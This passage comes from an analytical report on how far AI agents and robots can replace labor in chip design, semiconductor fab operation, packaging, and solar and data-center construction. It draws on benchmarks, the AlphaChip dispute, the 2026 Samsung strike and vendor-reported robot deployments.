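All the estimates for factories come from periods when firms responded to higher wages by buying equipment that people then operated, such as lathes, conveyor belts and computers. Better statistics can't fix this limitation. A robot that could do everything a technician does would act like another technician, not like more equipment for technicians to operate, so past values of σ may be of little use for predicting how easily such robots could replace workers.

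In their theory, Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can fully replace a researcher, and add its copies to the human researchers to get total labor. The σ between labor and computing power stays the same, but labor is no longer fixed. If robots can replace fab workers in the same way, output has no ceiling even with σ at 0.5 forever, as long as companies can keep building both more equipment and more robots to run it.

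Oberfield and Raval's historical results partly support the idea that automation can steadily replace labor even when σ is low. Labor's share of income in American manufacturing fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011. With σ below 1, the rise in wages relative to the cost of capital should have increased that share. Oberfield and Raval attribute a fall of 20 percentage points between 1970 and 2010 to shifts in demand from labor to capital, which they treat separately from σ. Automation is one likely cause of these shifts, but their measure would also include others, such as moving labor-intensive work abroad.

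σ itself could change too. Knoblach and Stöckl conclude from their review that it is not a fixed property of technology, since it also depends on what consumers buy and on institutions. Gechert and colleagues find that computers and other equipment replace labor more easily than buildings do, which hints that the type of machine matters. But the change over time has been slow. Estimates in their sample rise by about 0.004 a year, and they calculate that at this pace a value of 1 would fit the literature in about 175 years. In Oberfield and Raval's data σ fell. Decades of industrial robots and computers have not made capital and labor substitutes.

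Oberfield and Raval also consider whether high wages might encourage labor-saving inventions. In their model, such inventions move σ closer to 1 but never past it. However, the model covers only inventions that complement either capital or labor, so it does not rule out machines that replace workers.

People who expect a ceiling can answer that the tasks left to people would then limit output, in line with Lee's argument about the last one percent of a job. The CES formula can represent this with tasks as the inputs. Suppose that σ between tasks is 0.5, that workers' tasks initially make up 30 percent of cost, and that there are unlimited machines for all the other tasks.

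| Workers' tasks that machines take over | Ceiling if displaced workers leave | Ceiling if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 33 | 333 |
| 99% | 333 | 33,000 |
| 100% | None | None |

A ceiling remains until machines can do every task, but partial automation raises it a great deal, especially when people can move to the work that is left. The lower column of figures is closer to the truth where people can't move freely, as at Lee's mine in Chile or with repairs that only a few specialists can do.

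The value of σ between tasks could also be lower than the published estimates. Those estimates include cases in which firms automated a task with a machine they could already buy. The remaining tasks, for which no such machine exists, may be harder to do without. At a σ of 0.3, automating 90 percent of the work would raise the ceiling only from 1.7 to 4.5 if the displaced workers left.

Past estimates are therefore a poor guide to how much a fab full of capable robots could produce, but a better guide to what happens if AI mainly makes existing equipment cheaper. If machines can do some of the remaining tasks but not all, the ceiling on output depends on which tasks they still can't do and how many people can do those tasks. The ceiling disappears once machines can do every necessary task, a threshold Cotra calls adequacy.

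## Experiments with AI in chip design and process engineering

If output is limited by the tasks machines still can't do, researchers can test AI on those tasks directly. Chip design and process engineering are natural places to start because most of the work is cognitive. AI agents (language models that can run tools and revise their own work) now write working hardware code and have designed small processors. They do much better when a computer can check the result quickly and cheaply.

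### From specification to sign-off

Engineers turn a chip's specification, the list of requirements, into hardware code, usually in Verilog. They verify the code, lay out the circuit, and then run sign-off, a final round of checks on timing and manufacturability. After sign-off, they hand the design over to the fab, a step called tape-out.

Most benchmarks supply the specification, so they don't test whether AI can decide what to build. Agents score best at writing short pieces of hardware code. The VerilogEval benchmark takes its exercises from a practice website and grades the code by simulating it. *RTL-BenchLS* (2026) reports that agents such as VerilogCoder and MAGE pass more than 90 percent of them, but argues that such exercises are too small and narrow to represent real projects. Scores are lower on CVDP, where agents have to edit files, run tools and find bugs. *Exploring the Agentic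 Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) describes leading models' results there as relatively low.

Verification is harder because a design can pass its tests and still be wrong. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on writing hardware code for circuits that run small language models. These circuits store intermediate results and reuse them for later words, so a wrong value in memory may not affect the output until several words later. Across 9,136 attempts, OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did best, scoring about 25 out of 100. The score multiplies the rate of correct designs by the rate of successful speed-ups, so an agent that succeeded half the time at both would get 25.

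When a failed test showed agents the first wrong value in memory as well as the wrong output, their success rate rose by 25 to 47 percentage points, and the agent time per accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. But when Wang and colleagues retested 69 of the accepted designs with new inputs and conditions, 45 failed.

Layout adds physical constraints. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 layout tasks and found that they understood the concepts much better than they could carry out the work in design software. In *IC-Atlas*, Wong (2026) tested six agents on the whole path from specification to layout, using separate programs to check whether each circuit worked and met the physical requirements. Across 396 runs, the agents produced an acceptable design in 25 percent of digital runs and 35 percent of analog runs. Typical failures were losing a working version while trying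 to improve it and not repairing a fault after the tools had identified it.

There is less evidence on sign-off. *OpenLayout* (2026), another layout benchmark, gives extra weight to timing analysis and physical verification because they are costly and critical in industry. Its timing questions come from job interviews for layout engineers, and three senior engineers agreed on the answers. A good score would show that an agent can answer such questions as well as an employer expects of a new hire, but not that a company could trust it to approve a design for manufacture.

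### Agents that design whole processors

In March 2026 the company Verkor reported that its agent had designed a simple processor on its own in 12 hours. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave the agent a 219-word list of requirements, some manuals and Spike, a program that simulates how a processor of this type should behave. The agent wrote and reviewed a design proposal, coded and tested each module, then compared the whole processor with Spike step by step. When the layout software showed that signals would arrive too late, the agent changed the code and tried again.

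According to the design software, the processor runs at 1.48 GHz, slightly below the required 1.6 GHz. It performs about as well as a low-end Intel chip from 2011. Krishna and colleagues used an academic design kit and do not report manufacturing the chip.

Nobody helped the agent during the run, but Krishna and colleagues still consider experienced architects essential. In one case the agent assumed that fewer lines of dependent code would make a faster circuit, which confuses hardware with software. The requirements also had to be very precise. Without a limit on the number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. *CHIA* (2026) cites a follow-up in which a later version of the agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models.

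Other projects involved people more closely. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), a human architect helped an agent debug several small processors. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and verified the code, while a human set goals, suggested directions, approved the work and decided when to stop. They ran the processor on an FPGA, a chip that users can reconfigure after manufacture, so they could measure its real speed without waiting for a fab to make it.

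A startup claims that AI agents devised the architecture of a processor called Frostbite as well as its code, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). The startup says the processor delivers 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads that AI had not tuned. Both figures come from tests before manufacture.

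### AI's part in a manufactured chip

OpenAI has working samples of Jalapeño, a chip that AI helped to design. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, an established chip company, to run language models. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the team explore designs, shorten verification and improve the arithmetic circuits, and the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out.

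*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the time from the first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months. *RSI 的新闭环* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese review of AI in chip design, gives the usual development time as 18 to 24 months. The size of the apparent saving therefore depends on the starting point used to measure development time.

Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI credits AI with shrinking two kinds of computing unit on the chip by 8 and 10 percent. The saved space can hold more computing power, but these figures don't measure how much of the engineers' work AI did. When OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, it wrote only that its models had accelerated parts of the design and optimization. Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. Shan and colleagues also attribute the project's speed to heavy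 spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

### The AlphaChip dispute

The best-known dispute about AI in chip design concerns one layout task, the placement of a chip's large blocks. These blocks are mostly memory, and their positions affect the chip's speed, power use and size. In 2021 Google researchers described in *Nature* a system, later named AlphaChip, that learned to place them by trial and error. It put the blocks on a grid one at a time and then received a score based on estimated wire length, density and congestion. The researchers claimed that in under six hours the system produced layouts at least as good as those of human experts on all key measures.

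Google did not release everything outsiders needed to repeat the work. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the missing parts and found that AlphaChip did worse than both human experts and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer that worsen the result. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, combined their results with an unpublished evaluation from inside Google and concluded that AlphaChip also lagged behind commercial software. *Nature* investigated Google's paper, upheld it in 2024 and published an addendum. Google released a trained version of the system at the same time (Google DeepMind, *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*).

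In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied to critics that Cheng's group had not trained AlphaChip on other designs first, although learning from other designs is its main advantage over older methods. They said the group had also used far less computing power, stopped the training too early and tested the system on outdated chip technology. They added that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

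Cheng's group then repeated the tests to meet these objections, using Google's own trained version, about ten times as many data-collecting processes as before, and twice the recommended amount of training. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which they have since extended to cover events up to November 2025, reports these tests and adds designs in 7-nanometer technology. The table shows their results for one of these designs, a processor with four cores. The timing column shows the total time by which signals arrive late, so lower is better.

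| Method | Wiring (meters) | Timing shortfall (nanoseconds) | Computing (processor-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, trained by Google | 8.9 | 1,449 | About 19,600 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | About 780 |
| Commercial software | 6.1 | 240 | About 5 |
| Human experts | 6.5 | 357 | None counted (under 12 hours of work) |

AlphaChip did better on some other designs. In nine comparisons with annealing, it had better timing in six, although annealing needed less wiring in seven. Cheng and colleagues also found that the score AlphaChip learned from was a poor predictor of final timing. Among good layouts of one design, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.09, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Goldie's group had called it unfair to compare AlphaChip with commercial software released years later, but Cheng's group tried a 2019 version of that software on one design,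 and it performed about as well as the newer version.

The best evidence for AlphaChip is Google's own use of it. Goldie and colleagues report that Google used it for 10, 15 and 25 blocks in three successive generations of its AI chips, and for seven blocks of a general-purpose processor in 2024. In a blind test on 20 blocks in 2020, engineers preferred AlphaChip's layouts to one commercial program's by 13 to 4 and to another's by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, announced that it extended the method for its own chips. The AlphaChip team has since founded a company, Ricursive, that was worth $4 billion after an early funding round, according to Huxiu.

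Outsiders can't check the blind test, because Google's designs are secret and software licenses forbid such public comparisons. Both sides could be right if training on Google's AI chips prepares AlphaChip well for the next Google AI chip but poorly for other designs. Either way, AlphaChip replaces little labor. Google has claimed that the system saves thousands of hours of human effort per chip generation, Data Center Dynamics reported. Even 10,000 hours is about five engineer-years, compared with the roughly 1,100 that a leading design takes by the earlier estimate.

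### Engineers and algorithms in a simulated etching tool

Layout software can try thousands of arrangements, but an engineer developing a manufacturing process can run only about a hundred experiments, because each one uses a wafer and time on an expensive machine and an electron microscope. Process engineers have to find a workable recipe before fab automation can repeat it.

In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of etching equipment, turned the search for a process recipe into a game. Players chose settings such as pressure, power, gas flows and temperature to etch a deep, narrow hole of a certain shape. A simulator based on physics and existing data showed the result of each recipe. Each recipe cost $1,000 and each batch of recipes a further $1,000, and the player who reached the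 target at the lowest total cost won.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Junior engineers spent about twice as much as senior ones to make the same progress.

Kanarik and colleagues also tested three versions of Bayesian optimization, a method that builds a statistical model from past results and uses it to choose the next experiment. The algorithms started with 32 random recipes and no built-in information about etching. The researchers ran each version 100 times, and only 13 of the 300 runs beat the best engineer. They let one of the losing runs continue to the end, and it cost $739,000.

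When the engineer started and an algorithm finished, the best algorithm and switching point brought the median cost to $52,000, half of what the engineer needed alone. Switching too early usually cost more than having the engineer work alone, and switching too late meant extra experiments that added more cost than useful information.

People did better early because they knew which settings were worth trying. Restricting settings to the ranges that the engineer set raised a random recipe's chance of meeting the target from 0.003 percent to 0.27 percent. Near the target, the engineers struggled to get every measurement right at once. Unlike the algorithms, which changed many settings together, they almost always changed only one or two at a time. This made the results easier to explain but probably slowed the engineers down at this stage.

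The game covers a single etching step, and the simulator lacks the drift and noise of real equipment. Its rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. After the random start, they submitted one recipe per batch at $2,000 per recipe, while the engineers averaged four per batch and paid about $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also did not use the images of the etched hole. The most important limit today is that they began with no knowledge. An agent built on a language model would at least know the textbook chemistry, so it might take over from the engineers earlier, unless the useful knowledge is the unwritten kind that Lee describes in his debate with Cotra.

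Later work has moved from simulators to real equipment. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an algorithm optimized the growth of a thin film on a deposition machine, and researchers extracted rules from its results. A person working without the algorithm then followed a strategy based on those rules and nearly matched its best result in 58 runs. The film was made for research, not as a step in making a commercial chip. Related work aims to replace some physical experiments with predictions. For example, *EPreNet* trains a neural network to predict the shape that etching will produce.

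### The cost of checking

AI does best in these experiments where a computer can grade each attempt. Verkor's agent could compare its processor with Spike any number of times and correct its mistakes. In AIChipBench, one full check of a mid-sized design took 162 minutes, so a 12-hour attempt had time for only four checks. An etching experiment on a real wafer costs more than $1,000. According to Krishna and colleagues, a tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the chips come back months later. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, and a revised version was still in the fab in August 2026.

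A low success rate also matters less when designs are easy to check. If an agent succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will include at least one success 94 percent of the time. A company could run the agent ten times and keep a design that works, provided it can tell which ones do. But when Wang's group retested designs that had been accepted, two thirds were faulty. An undetected fault is far more expensive after tape-out than in a benchmark.

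Someone also has to provide a way to check the AI's work. Spike was available because Verkor's processor follows a published standard, and Wang's group provided an exact reference for every circuit. Engineers working on a new kind of chip have to decide what counts as correct and which situations to test. Krishna and colleagues note that estimates often put verification at more than half of a design's total cost. By those estimates, if AI did everything else for free and verification stayed as it is, the cost would fall by less than half. The benchmarks are good evidence that AI can write hardware code, but they do little to show that a chip company could do without its verification engineers.

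### Replacing designers or trying more designs

A company whose agents do part of the design work can employ fewer designers or try more designs. Verkor's team expects companies to try more designs, with groups of 100 or more engineers splitting into smaller teams that explore different ideas and finish the most complex chips in 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36. Verkor has a commercial interest in this forecast, which goes far beyond the small processor that its agent designed. But companies could plausibly use agents to do more design work, because designers are scarce. Huxiu reports that about 53 percent of semiconductor companies have trouble finding engineers who know advanced design software.

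The makers of that software are also selling agents. Synopsys, one of the largest, introduced seven specialized agents in September 2026 and planned to make them generally available by the end of the year, according to Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. They can work alongside a customer's own models and agents. Wide use of these agents would show that they are worth their price, but not that design could continue without engineers.

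An agent that only helps designers would raise the limit on output but not remove it. To remove it, agents would also have to choose the architecture, decide what to test and approve the result. Agents that only help could still speed up AI progress for some time, and in the model by Davidson and colleagues, even partial automation of research outside software adds to the feedback loop. But only some of the extra designs would become chips, because taking a design beyond simulation requires money for a tape-out and fab capacity.

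## Automation in operating chip factories

TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, using 305 manufacturing technologies. Leading fabs have long used machines to move wafers along the many production routes this variety requires. Most of the remaining human work is looking after the machines, and a labor dispute at Samsung in 2026 gave a rare indication of how much output depends on this work.

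### A wafer's route

Wafers travel in sealed pods that typically hold 25 each. A small vehicle on a ceiling rail picks up a pod, carries it across the fab and lowers it onto the front of a machine, called a tool. A robot arm inside the tool takes out the wafers one at a time. TSMC has extended its transport system to connect several large fabs. People still carry the wafer containers in some older fabs, according to EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026).

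Dispatching software picks the next pod of wafers for each tool and loads the recipe for that step. Its choices are limited because some wafers spoil if they wait too long between steps, and engineers may have approved a tool for only some products.

Process control software then corrects the recipe for gradual drift. For a polishing tool, a simple rule is

new polishing time = old time + w × (measured thickness − target thickness) ÷ removal rate.

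Suppose the last batch came out at 104 nanometers instead of 100, and the tool removes 2 nanometers per second. Two more seconds would correct the whole error. But measurements are noisy, so the weight w is usually below 1. If w is 0.3, the software adds 0.6 seconds and waits for the next measurement.

Sensors record pressure, temperature and gas flow during each run. If a reading leaves its normal range, fault detection software can stop the tool and put the wafers on hold. Inspection tools photograph a sample of wafers between steps, and software sorts the defects by type. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC described using AI for dispatching, tuning, process control, diagnosis and inspection, and said this frees engineers to concentrate on solving problems.

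### The work left to people

Samsung's fabs still need people for equipment maintenance, parts supply and facility upkeep, according to 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, a Korean newspaper report. Equipment maintenance is the most demanding of these. Technicians shut down a tool, open its chamber, clean off deposits, replace worn parts and restore the vacuum. Then they requalify the tool by running test wafers until the results match those from before the shutdown. If the repair is unplanned, they also have to find out what went wrong.

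A new tool needs power, gases, cooling water and exhaust, and engineers have to adjust it until its wafers match those from the tools already in use. Field engineers from the tool's maker do much of this work.

Other engineers investigate why yield, the share of chips that work, is low. When chips fail their final tests, the cause may be hundreds of steps earlier. Software can quickly find which tools the bad wafers had in common, but someone may still have to cut a chip open and examine it under a microscope. Engineers also handle exceptions. For example, when a batch is on hold after an ambiguous measurement, they decide whether to let it continue, repeat a step or scrap it.

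### A night shift with fewer workers

On April 23, 2026, many of Samsung's unionized workers attended a pay protest and then skipped the night shift at its South Korean chip plants. The union said that production during the shift fell by 18 percent for memory chips and by 58 percent at Samsung's foundry, which makes chips that other companies design. Samsung declined to comment (Jin, 2026, *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says*, Reuters).

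The drop in output ranged from 3 to 33 percent on individual memory lines and from 43 to 74 percent on foundry lines. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* attributes the difference to product variety. A memory line makes large numbers of a few standard products and runs almost by itself once it is stable, while a foundry line may handle hundreds of designs at once and needs skilled staff at many steps. AI needs both kinds of chip, so it would be misleading to give a single level of automation for all fabs.

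According to TrendForce, the figures count wafer transfers during the shift. They don't measure lost chips, and Samsung may have made up some of the work later. Estimating σ from them would also require the number of workers who stayed away.

A single shift probably understates how much a fab depends on its staff, because stopped tools accumulate when nobody restarts them. If tools stop at random at a constant rate, and an average of 18 percent are idle over the first eight hours, about a third will be idle at the end of the shift and more than 97 percent after three days. Some of Samsung's staff came to work that night, so a fab with no staff might stop even sooner.

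The union was already planning an 18-day strike from May 21, and Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 45,000 members were expected to join. Samsung began to slow its lines a week early. According to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026), an abrupt stop upsets the temperature and pressure inside tools and can ruin wafers worth hundreds of billions of won (100 billion won was about $67 million). An analyst cited by Tom's Hardware estimated that restarting the lines after an 18-day stop could take another two to three weeks.

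A fab needs staff even during a strike. Samsung told its unions that 7,087 people would have to come in each day, 2,396 for safety and 4,691 to protect equipment and unfinished wafers, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics tells union that 7,087 essential workers would be needed* (2026). A court had just ordered the unions to keep this work at normal staffing. Samsung had a reason to set the number high, since people on the list could not join the strike, but the number still suggests that a fab can't simply be shut down and left unattended.

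*Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that by early June Samsung had a wage deal that paid chip workers up to 100 times as much as smartphone staff. Its headline describes the gap as a split in bonuses. High profits on chips probably explain much of the gap, but workers who can halt a fab also have strong bargaining power, as one would expect if they and the machines are complements.

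### Measured gains and company targets

Chipmakers publish little about tool uptime, yield or cycle time (how long a wafer takes to get through the factory), because competitors could use the information. Staff per wafer is easier to calculate. TSMC's figure fell slightly in 2025, but this could be because its factories were fuller rather than more automated.

SK hynix, a Korean memory maker, reports a more specific gain. Software that draws on its engineers' past judgments has cut the time for tasks such as equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than 50 percent, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030* (2026). That sounds like a large step, but its effect on output is probably much smaller. The share of time that a tool is available is

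availability = time between stops ÷ (time between stops + repair time).

If a tool runs for 200 hours between stops and takes 10 hours to repair, it is available 95.2 percent of the time. Halving the repair time raises that to 97.6 percent, so the tool produces only about 2.4 percent more. This supports Lee's doubt that automation would greatly speed up an existing fab. The working hours SK hynix saves could still matter more for staffing additional fabs, where Cotra sees the economic pressure.

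SK hynix wants an autonomous fab by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, told an NVIDIA conference that demand for AI chips was growing faster than manufacturing could expand (The Korea Times, 2026). Because new fabs take a long time to build, he said, the company also has to get more out of its existing ones. The plan includes smarter ceiling transport and mobile robots with cameras, which SK hynix expects to reduce its stock of spare parts by about 30 percent.

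Samsung plans to turn all its plants into "AI autonomous factories" by 2030 and to introduce humanoid robots in phases. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics to Transform All Plants into AI Autonomous Factories by 2030* (2026) defines such a factory as one that uses AI across all its manufacturing processes. By that definition, Samsung could meet the target with thousands of people still working in its plants.

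Samsung has set up a robotics team that will choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and put robots to work in its chip fabs from 2028. Preventive maintenance is likely to be the first target, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*. If the first robots start in 2028, a fab with no maintenance staff by 2030 seems very unlikely.

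Micron, the American memory maker, is talking with Samsung and SK hynix about common charging equipment for mobile robots. Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance to pave way for*, presents this as groundwork for unmanned manufacturing, but EconoTimes reports that the talks are among working-level staff and have produced no specification or schedule. TSMC uses the term "intelligent fab", and its description of one still includes engineers.

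Samsung and SK hynix are investing in AI for their chip factories. NVIDIA announced that more than 50,000 of its processors would power an "AI factory" for Samsung's chipmaking, including to predict when equipment will need maintenance. SK hynix plans to install 2,000 at its Cheongju site, according to TrendForce's *AI Agents Enter Chipmaking*. The processors can help diagnose a faulty pump, but a worker still has to replace it.

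### Robots for maintenance

Lam Research, which makes etching equipment, introduced a maintenance robot called Dextro in December 2024. Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset* describes it as an arm on a mobile cart that a technician or engineer operates, with interchangeable attachments for different jobs. At launch it worked only with certain Lam etching tools, but Lam planned to add others in 2025, according to Ali (2024), *Lam Research's Dextro robot brings 2x precision to semiconductor maintenance*.

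A Samsung executive quoted by The Robot Report said that Dextro's error-free maintenance helps improve yield, and called it a milestone toward the autonomous fab. The statement is good evidence that Samsung is interested. However, the Dextro robot needs an operator, so it takes over parts of a technician's job while the technician stays in the fab.

Lam and Samsung both emphasize accuracy more than saved labor, and a rough calculation suggests why. At TSMC's average price of about $8,200 per wafer, a pod of 25 is worth about $205,000. If a robot saves four hours of a technician's time per job, at an assumed $100 an hour, it saves $400 in labor. Assuming a botched job ruins one pod, that saving disappears if the robot's failure rate is 0.2 percentage points higher than the technicians' rate. If its failure rate is one percentage point lower, it saves an average of about $2,050 worth of wafers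 per job, five times the saving on labor.

Real losses can be larger. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* notes that a small oil leak can cause millions of dollars of damage if nobody catches it early. People also cause contamination by shedding skin and hair, even in cleanroom suits. A fab could therefore have good reasons to buy maintenance robots even if it kept nearly as many technicians, and to test the robots for a long time first.

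### Why the last workers are hard to remove

Repairing faults in a fab is hard to automate because the faults are rare and varied. A robot can practice a scheduled cleaning hundreds of times, but it may encounter a particular cracked fitting only once, on a tool that engineers have modified since installation. Some of what people know about such a tool isn't written down.

Staffing also does not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of repairs. A hypothetical fab with 1,000 tools that each need one unplanned repair a month would have about 33 repairs a day. If robots handled 95 percent of them, fewer than two a day would remain. But if those could require any of 20 specialties at any hour, the fab would need someone from each specialty on duty around the clock. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so the fab would need at least 84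 specialists.

This is the same problem as at Lee's mine in Chile, but a fab has more ways around it. Neighboring fabs can share specialists, and an expert can guide a less specialized technician by video. AI may help sooner than robots, by giving one technician the knowledge of several specialists. If every technician in the example could cover four specialties, 21 people would be enough. SK hynix began testing an AI agent for equipment maintenance in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix Completes Development of In-house Generative AI 'GaiA'*.

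The tools are another obstacle, because their makers designed them for human hands. A technician may have to reach behind a pipe, loosen a bolt by feel and notice that a seal hasn't seated properly. A robot would need an arm that fits into the same space and sensors good enough to detect the same things.

Toolmakers could redesign the tools instead. Parts that wear out could sit in cartridges that slide out from the front, with fasteners that release in one motion and connectors that align themselves. The tool would need to confirm electronically that power and gas were off before the robot reached in, and that the seal was tight afterward. Robots and tools from different makers would also need common interfaces. The industry did something similar when it adopted standard pods and loading ports for 12-inch wafers, which let one transport system serve every maker's tools. But a pod only has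 to fit the outside of a tool, while maintenance involves thousands of different parts inside.

So far, most of the changes involve software. TrendForce, citing Korean media, reports that Samsung requires suppliers to include AI agents in newly ordered tools. Samsung has also built a platform for sharing process data with equipment and parts makers in real time. TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026) describes the platform as a foundation for an unmanned fab and a way to reduce the power of strikes. Neither step makes a chamber easier for a robot to open. Lam's Dextro robot comes closer to that goal, but Lam adapted it to tools it already sold. New designs would also reach existing fabs slowly, since chipmakers usually keep working tools for years.

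### Packaging and testing

Manual work has lasted longer in packaging plants than in fabs. A fab moves identical wafers in identical pods, while a packaging line turns wafers into chips of many shapes and sizes, which move on various trays and carriers. Workers may have to swap fixtures and adjust the machines each time the product changes. Companies also put many packaging plants in low-wage countries, which weakened the case for automation.

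*The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023), a literature review, cites an analysis that describes fully automated assembly and testing as achievable, but it gives no date. The most recent trial is at SK hynix, which is introducing AI agents in stages on its packaging and testing lines in Cheongju. TrendForce reports that the company is checking how reliable the agents are in production and expects to finish by the end of 2026. SK hynix has not disclosed which equipment is involved. It has tied the performance targets of the employees who approve new equipment to getting the AI software validated and into use, which gives them a personal stake in a favorable result.

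AI chips may speed up automation in packaging. A faulty packaging step can ruin a processor and several stacks of memory that have already been through a fab, so accuracy is worth more than it is for a cheap chip. The leading method also places the dies on a piece of silicon made much like any other wafer, so packaging plants can use the same kinds of transport and process control as fabs. These plants would still need people to maintain the tools, as fabs do.

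## Automation in power construction and data centers

Construction sites are hard for robots because crews and their tools move around the building and the workplace changes every day. In a fab, by contrast, wafers travel to machines that stay in one place for years. Construction robots have done best on sites that resemble a factory floor, such as a flat solar farm or the bare concrete slab of a data center. The companies that sell the robots reported most of the published gains, and each gain covers only one or a few of the many tasks on a site.

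### Solar farms and power lines

A large solar farm can need hundreds of thousands of steel piles to hold up its panels. Noah Ready-Campbell, who runs the piling robot company Built Robotics, described the manual work in an interview with theCUBE, a technology video channel. A surveyor marks the position of every pile, sometimes using 50 colors to distinguish the types of pile. One worker drives a forklift along the rows while two others slide the piles off. A two-person crew then lifts and drives each pile, which can weigh 800 pounds, and someone checks its position afterward. Built's robots, which are ordinary excavators with added sensors, software and baskets of piles, combine these steps.

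In 2023, pv magazine reported Built's estimate that its newly launched robot would install 300 piles a day with a two-person crew, compared with 100 for a conventional team. Results in the field are more modest. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports that ten robots drive nearly 1,000 piles a day at the solar site for Meta's Hyperion data center project. That is about 100 per robot, or 200 per pair if they work in pairs, as Ready-Campbell says they usually do. He also says that a customer's time study found about twice as many piles per hour of labor as with traditional crews, though this figure comes from Built rather than directly from the customer.

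Repeat orders are better evidence that the robots are useful. Blattner, a large American builder of solar farms, signed a $75 million contract with Built after using its robots on seven projects with a total capacity of more than 1,000 megawatts, according to The Robot Report's *Blattner awards Built Robotics $75M contract for physical AI* (2026). Trained operators still manage the robots from a safe distance, according to Construction Equipment's *Blattner Deploys Robots on Solar Projects*. Built also depends on ordinary machinery, and Ready-Campbell says it can't buy suitable excavators fast enough.

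Other robots place the panels. Maximo, a company incubated by the American utility AES, installed 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, an AES complex in California, and expanded from one robot to four during the project. Crews working with the robots installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly twice the usual rate in the region, according to PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Maximo reported this figure itself, and AES was its customer.

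The saving is small compared with the whole project. Maximo mentions data from 180,000 installation cycles, about the number of panels in 100 megawatts. At 24 panels per person per hour, 180,000 panels take 7,500 hours of work, and at half that rate they take 15,000. The robots would save at most 7,500 hours, or just under four worker-years. If 200 people worked on such a project for six months, the saving would be about 4 percent of their time.

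The Robot Report described an earlier version of the robot that unboxed, placed and attached panels while a tractor towed it along the row. Connecting the panels and building the substation are separate jobs. Built's robots can also dig cable trenches, and ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project* mentions autonomous loaders that delivered panels to installers in New York State. But a contractor who wants to automate most of a solar farm's construction has to combine machines from many suppliers. Maximo's chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, advises starting with one robot, because each one changes how a contractor plans, buys and moves materials, and he considers it impossible to take on ten at once.

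Solar farms matter for AI because solar panels and batteries make up more than 80 percent of new American power capacity, according to Built. Building a solar farm also means repeating the same few steps over a huge area. Building a gas or nuclear plant involves far less repetition, so robots that drive piles and place panels would help little there.

Stringing power lines is partly mechanized. Crews first run a light rope through pulleys on every tower. A helicopter or drone can carry the rope from tower to tower, which saves hauling it across rivers and hillsides. A winch then pulls through heavier ropes and finally the cable, while a braking machine at the other end keeps the cable off the ground. Line workers still go up each tower to move the cable from its pulley to a permanent clamp, and they adjust its sag and join the ends. The drone speeds up only the first step, and it can't start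 until other crews have put up the towers.

### Earthmoving and drilling for data centers

Data center builders have to move earth before they can lay foundations. Bedrock Robotics equips excavators to dig and load trucks on their own. On a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest, its excavators worked with human truck drivers and had moved more than 65,000 of a planned 700,000 cubic yards of earth and rock when ENR reported on the project. The contractor's project manager said the machines accounted for about 10 percent of utilization on the site.

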